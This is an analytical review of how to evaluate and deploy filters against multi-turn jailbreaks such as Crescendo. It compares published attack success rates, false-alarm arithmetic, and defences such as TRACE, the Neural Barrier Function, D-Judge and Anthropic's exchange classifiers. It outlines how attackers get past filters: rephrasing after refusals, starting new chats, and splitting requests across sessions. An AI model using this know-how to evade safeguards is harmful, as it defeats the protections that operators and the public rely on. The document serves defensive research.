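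A detector can also score well on a synthetic collection by learning the wrong thing. In a public dataset built from CoSafe, every gradual attack had three user messages and every conversation in the comparison group had one, so counting messages gave an AUC of 1.0. CRA-Bench avoids this by keeping the length fixed, but CRA-Net's score on it depended partly on the wording. Its AUC fell from 0.993 to 0.829 when the researchers repeated the experiment with reworded templates. When they trained it on four types of attack and tested it on a fifth, its AUC averaged 0.628 across the five possible choices, which is poor for a filter that would have to catch new kinds of attack.

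### Attempts and successes

If a user tries Crescendo and the model refuses at the last step, a filter that flags the conversation is correct when the labels mark attempted jailbreaks, but the flag counts as a false positive when they mark only successful ones.

Hu and colleagues point out that existing datasets differ on whether a failed jailbreak attempt counts as an attack. They keep each dataset's own definition, so their recall may mix successful attacks with failed ones. SpecGuard's test counted a conversation as an attack only if it contained a harmful reply. The test collection consists of jailbreak attempts, so many of the false alarms were probably failed attacks, which an operator might well want to know about.

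*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) covers a related problem, detecting when an attacker has taken over an AI agent that uses tools to carry out tasks. One detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs, 21.8% of failed attacks and 38.7% of harmless runs that were difficult to tell from attacks. Its false-positive rate could therefore be anywhere from 11.8% to 38.7%, depending on which of these runs the tester put in the harmless group.

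How to label the conversations depends on the filter's job. Successful attacks matter most for a filter that checks replies for forbidden content. A filter that acts before the model replies has to judge attempts, because nobody knows yet whether the attack will work. Failed attempts also help identify users who keep trying. The clearest test would report separate flagging rates for successful attacks, failed attacks and harmless conversations.

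### When attacks are rare

Even a realistic test can make a detector's alarms look too reliable if it contains too many attacks. In the Zscaler test, 41.7% of the conversations were attacks, and the detector had 92.1% recall and a 2.8% false-positive rate, so 95.9% of its alarms were correct. On a public chat service, the vast majority of conversations are presumably harmless, so a smaller share of alarms would be correct at the same recall and false-positive rate.

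Suppose that 1,000 of a million conversations are attacks. The filter catches 92.1% of them, or 921. It also flags 2.8% of the 999,000 harmless conversations, or 27,972. Only 921 of its 28,893 alarms are correct, about 3%. In general:

share of alarms that are correct = (recall × attack share) / (recall × attack share + false-positive rate × harmless share)

The result changes enormously with the number of attacks, even though the filter stays the same:

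| Attacks per million conversations | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 417,000 (as in the test) | 384,057 | 16,324 | 95.9% |
| 10,000 | 9,210 | 27,720 | 24.9% |
| 1,000 | 921 | 27,972 | 3.2% |
| 100 | 92 | 27,997 | 0.3% |

The true share of attacks will vary between services, and the lower rows are only examples. The detector for hijacked agents shows the same effect. It had a respectable AUC of 0.879, but if 2% of runs were attacks, it would raise 12.2 false alarms for every correct one. At that rate, 11.7% of its alarms would be correct if the comparison group contained only ordinary harmless runs, and 3.9% if it contained only the hard cases.

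A filter can still be useful when 97% of its alarms are false. In the example with 1,000 attacks, it narrows a million conversations to about 29,000 that contain 92% of the attacks. A slower, more accurate check could then examine those. But the filter's alarms would be a very poor basis for banning users or ending their conversations.

For half of the alarms in that example to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 2.8% to about 0.09%, with no loss of recall. Most of the tests above are too small to measure a rate that low. JDPI raised no false alarms on 168 ordinary harmless conversations, but that result is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.8%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was below 0.09%, a tester would need roughly 3,250 harmless conversations with no false alarms, and those conversations would have to resemble the ones the filter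 will process in use.

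## Using the filter against live attackers

A filter's recall on recorded conversations doesn't reliably predict how many new attacks it would stop, because the attackers in the recordings weren't trying to get past it. A live attacker sees the refusal and can rephrase the request or start again. Recall also gives every attack the same weight, so a filter that mainly flags clumsy attempts, which the model would have refused anyway, can have high recall and add little protection.

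A more useful measure is the attack success rate with the filter running, for a stated number of attempts. In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) ran an automated single-message attack on a small model they had trained to resist jailbreaks. The attack succeeded on 11.7% of tasks within three attempts, 21.7% within five and 38.3% within ten. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the three-attempt figure would imply about 34% within ten, which is close to the measured rate.

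### Seven attacks on defended models

The main test in the same August 2026 study used seven automated multi-turn attacks on 120 harmful tasks. The target was Llama 3.1 8B, and a larger model wrote the attacker's messages. For Crescendo, the attacker had three conversations per task, each with up to ten rounds.

TRACE is a version of the target model that judges the conversation before each reply. It lists any signs of manipulation, scores how plausible an innocent reading and a hostile reading are, and rates the conversation from 1 to 5, but the user sees only the answer. At 1 or 2 it answers normally, at 3 it gives only general information, and at 4 or 5 it declines.

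The last column of the table gives the share of sensitive but harmless requests that each system answered in full, averaged over two collections:

| Defence | Crescendo success | Average success, seven attacks | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 74.9% | 93.0% |
| Llama Guard 3, whole conversation | 49.1% | 55.1% | 90.3% |
| Neural Barrier Function | 60.0% | 50.6% | 87.5% |
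| Self-Reminder, whole conversation | 25.8% | 44.0% | 61.1% |
| STAIR | 10.0% | 31.4% | 53.1% |
| TRACE | 14.2% | 14.5% | 93.3% |

Llama Guard is the nearest public counterpart to Microsoft's approach because it is an existing detector that was given more of the conversation. Unlike Microsoft's input filters, it checked each reply in the context of the conversation, and a refusal replaced any reply it flagged. It stopped Crescendo on 30 of the 120 tasks, while the share of harmless requests answered fell by less than three percentage points. A company could fairly call this a significant reduction in successful attacks, though Crescendo's inventors could reasonably decline to call it a defence.

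The filter had almost no effect on two of the other attacks, X-Teaming (90.8% to 89.2%) and Chain of Attacks (98.3% to 94.2%). Miah and colleagues didn't run Llama Guard on single messages, so we can't tell how much the extra context helped.

Llama Guard increased the number of conversation rounds the attacker needed per successful Crescendo attack by a factor of 1.7, TRACE by 5.2 and STAIR by 8.1. STAIR, a model trained to reason about safety, was the strongest baseline overall, but it answered barely half of the harmless requests. Its lead over TRACE on Crescendo is only five tasks, which could be due to chance.

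TRACE was trained on conversations from five of the seven attacks, though not on the 120 test tasks, and its large average lead comes mostly from these five attacks. Those attacks succeeded 12.5% of the time on average against TRACE and 35.2% against STAIR. The two unfamiliar attacks averaged 19.6% against TRACE and 22.1% against STAIR. TRACE's advantage against new attacks may therefore be small, and its clearest advantage over STAIR is that it refuses far fewer harmless requests.

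Even the refusal figures come from single prompts, so they don't show how often TRACE would refuse someone like the nurse in the earlier example, who asks about overdoses throughout a conversation. TRACE also adds about 250 tokens of reasoning before an ordinary reply, and to use it, a developer has to retrain the model.

### The Neural Barrier Function

Hu, Robey and Liu (2025), in *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, designed the Neural Barrier Function as a separate filter that needs no access to the main model. It keeps a fixed-size numerical summary of the conversation, as DeepContext does. From this summary and the user's new message, a small network estimates the probability of each of several harm ratings for the exchange. It then calculates

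*h* = Pr(unsafe rating) − Pr(most likely safe rating)

and blocks the message if *h* + η is zero or more, where η is a safety margin. With a margin of zero, it blocks a message when the unsafe rating is at least as likely as any safe one.

The filter's designers, Hu, Robey and Liu, reported that it cut Crescendo's success on GPT-4o from 56.5% to 26.0%. In the TRACE study, Miah and colleagues found a smaller drop, from 74.2% to 60.0%. Much of the difference probably comes from the margin, which the designers set to 0.001 for GPT-4o and Miah and colleagues set to zero. When the designers used a margin of zero on an earlier 8B Llama model, Crescendo's success fell by a fifth, from 45.0% to 36.0%, which is almost the same proportional reduction as in the TRACE study.

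The stricter margin reduced attack success on that Llama model to 18.0%, but the filter also blocked harmless questions, which lowered the model's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, from 66.0% to 46.7%. With a margin of zero, the score was 64.5%. The two margins differ by only 0.001 on a scale from −1 to 1, so many harmless questions must have scored just below the threshold. Corll's test attacks had clustered similarly.

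Crescendo may pose a deeper problem for the filter. In the filter's equations, the model's replies help train the summary, but only the user's messages update it during use, so the filter has to infer what the model said.

The paper also proves a safety guarantee that holds if the score stays in the safe range for every message a user could plausibly send next. The working filter checks only the message it receives, and its network can misjudge that message, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

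### Whether blocking is enough

Automated attackers often use another language model, a judge, to score each reply and decide how to continue. Gong, Wei and colleagues (2026) designed *D-Judge* to mislead that judge rather than block anything. It rewrites the model's replies to sound more harmful while keeping their meaning, so that the attacker misjudges its progress.

In June 2026 they compared it with other defences on GPT-4o, using 159 harmful tasks and five attacks. The two history-tracking filters were the Neural Barrier Function and one proposed in *Temporal Context Awareness* (Kulkarni and Namer, 2025), which tracks cumulative risk across turns.

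| Defence | Crescendo success | Average success, five attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.8% | 58.3% |
| Llama Guard 3, single turns | 71.1% | 48.1% |
| WildGuard, single turns | 63.5% | 46.1% |
| Qwen3Guard, single turns | 54.7% | 40.4% |
| Neural Barrier Function | 75.5% | 50.2% |
| Temporal Context Awareness | 76.1% | 54.2% |
| D-Judge | 12.0% | 8.6% |

Both history-tracking filters did worse than all three guard models, which classified each turn separately. The filters also differ in size and training, so this doesn't show that history is useless. The Neural Barrier Function uses about 115 million parameters, compared with eight billion for Qwen3Guard. But a weak classifier isn't a good choice just because it processes the whole conversation.

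Gong and colleagues conclude that blocking individual turns after detecting malicious intent is not enough. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because they report how often attacks eventually succeeded but not how often the guards flagged a turn. An attack could have succeeded because the guard never flagged it, or because the attacker recovered after the guard blocked a turn. Fixing the first problem would require a better detector, while fixing the second would require a different response to alarms.

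Missed attacks probably account for a good part of the total. In the Louisville team's test, Llama Guard caught none of the 149 successful Crescendo attacks, although it received only the user's messages. To tell the two explanations apart, the researchers would need to report how many successful attacks came after at least one block.

The D-Judge result does support the narrower claim that automated attackers depend heavily on feedback. Some of the effect comes from attackers stopping too early because the judge wrongly reports success. When the researchers made X-Teaming continue past that point, its success rate against D-Judge rose from 17.0% to 30.8%, still far below the 73.0% without a defence.

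The study didn't test human attackers, who can read the reply and see whether it contains what they wanted. Rewriting also doesn't remove forbidden content that the model has already produced. The rewriter's instructions are to strip out warnings and hedges, which seems bad to do to every reply on a public chat service.

The choice of model can matter more than the choice of filter. X-Teaming succeeded on 11.0% of tasks against the newer GPT-5.4 with no defence, but on 58.0% against GPT-4o protected by Qwen3Guard.

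Results also depend on how researchers implement the attack. Gong and colleagues found that Crescendo succeeded 18.9% of the time against Llama-3-8B-Instruct hardened with circuit breakers, whereas Bullwinkel and colleagues reported 54.2% for the same kind of model. Their results were similar for the model without circuit breakers (61.0% and 64.2%). The success rate in one live test is therefore only a rough guide to another attacker's chances.

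### Checking each reply in context

A filter that holds each reply until it has been checked can judge the actual text, using the earlier turns as context. *One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that looks for the earliest turn at which delivering the proposed reply, combined with everything before it, would give the user enough to do harm.

This is a better target for blocking than general suspicion, because a user may ask several worrying questions without getting anything dangerous. Ma and colleagues, whose filter checks replies only after they are sent, argue that one partly helpful reply is rarely a complete safety violation. Their argument is reasonable for the early steps of an attack but not for the last step.

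Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed figures published by a developer. It describes filters for content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The previous generation had one classifier for prompts and another for replies. Attackers got past it by scattering a request through a longer text or by getting replies that looked harmless without the prompt. The new "exchange classifier" checks the reply as the model writes it, together with the conversation that led to it.

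Paid testers then looked for jailbreaks that would work on most of eight forbidden questions. The researchers counted a high-risk vulnerability when an attack got detailed answers to more than five:

| System | Computing cost, previous generation = 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
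| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Production version | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier halved the rate of vulnerabilities per query, but the comparison is based on only two vulnerabilities, so the difference could easily be chance. Jailbreaks that got answers to all eight questions also took longer to find. Testers needed an average of 27 hours for each of the four they found on the old system, and 100 hours for the only one they found on the new system.

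The compute figures are more reliable. In the production version, a probe checks every exchange using the main model's internal activity, which takes almost no extra compute. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system combines the two scores. This makes checking replies in context practical for a company with access to the model's internals. Developers who rent a model don't have that access, but they could use a text classifier that needs little compute as the first stage.

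Cunningham and colleagues measured the 0.05% refusal rate on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, in a trial alongside the live service. The rate includes any correct refusals, so at most 0.05% of traffic was wrongly refused. It is measured per query, so it can't be compared directly with the Zscaler detector's 2.8%, which is per conversation. If each conversation contained ten queries, up to 0.5% of conversations could contain a refusal.

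The filter also covers a much narrower subject than a general filter would, and most users never raise it. The testers were looking for broadly reusable jailbreaks, so the results don't measure how often Crescendo would get a single forbidden answer. Even on this subject, expert testers outside the main programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, using automated tools and substantial effort.

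### What to do after an alarm

An operator can log an alarm without acting on it. This gives no immediate protection, but it lets the operator measure false alarms on real traffic before the filter affects anyone. It also gives an attacker no sign that the filter has flagged the conversation.

Blocking the turn stops the reply and lets a harmless user carry on, but an attacker can rephrase and try again. A gentler option is to give general information, as TRACE does at a rating of 3. Another is to warn the main model about the risk and let it decide how to reply, as the system in *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (2025) does.

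Ending the conversation removes the context that Crescendo has built up. The attacker can rebuild it in a new chat, so this mostly delays them, but a harmless user flagged by mistake may lose an afternoon's work. When attacks are rare, most of the users affected will be harmless.

A person can weigh the evidence more carefully, but usually not before the user expects a reply. Reviewing the roughly 29,000 alarms in the earlier example of a million conversations would take more than 960 hours at two minutes each. Human review therefore makes most sense after a second automated check, especially before the operator suspends an account. For a single alarm, blocking the turn is usually the best default, with stronger measures for users who keep trying.

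To recognise those users, the filter needs a record that includes refused turns. If the software deletes each refused request and its refusal, the attacker can keep trying and every attempt will look like the first. TRACE instructs the model to treat repeated rewording after refusals as a strong sign of an attack, even if the latest version sounds milder. The operator can keep the filter's record separate from the history the main model receives.

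The record can also work against harmless users. Someone who gets a mistaken refusal will naturally rephrase the request, and the filter may count that as persistence. The operator should therefore give less weight to a refusal that a later check found to be wrong.

### Requests spread over several conversations

A conversation-level filter checks each chat separately. If a user spreads a request over several chats, each may be harmless by itself, and none has to contain the whole answer. Checking replies doesn't solve this, because the user can combine the pieces elsewhere. *Transient Turn Injection* (2026) argues for safety systems that model a user's intent across sessions.

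An operator could keep a risk record for each account, but false alarms would accumulate there too. With a 2.8% false-positive rate per conversation, a harmless user with 100 conversations would have about a 94% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors were independent. The operator would have to look for related requests instead of just counting alarms, and store sensitive information about everyone to catch a few attackers. This would still miss anyone who used several accounts or several companies' models.
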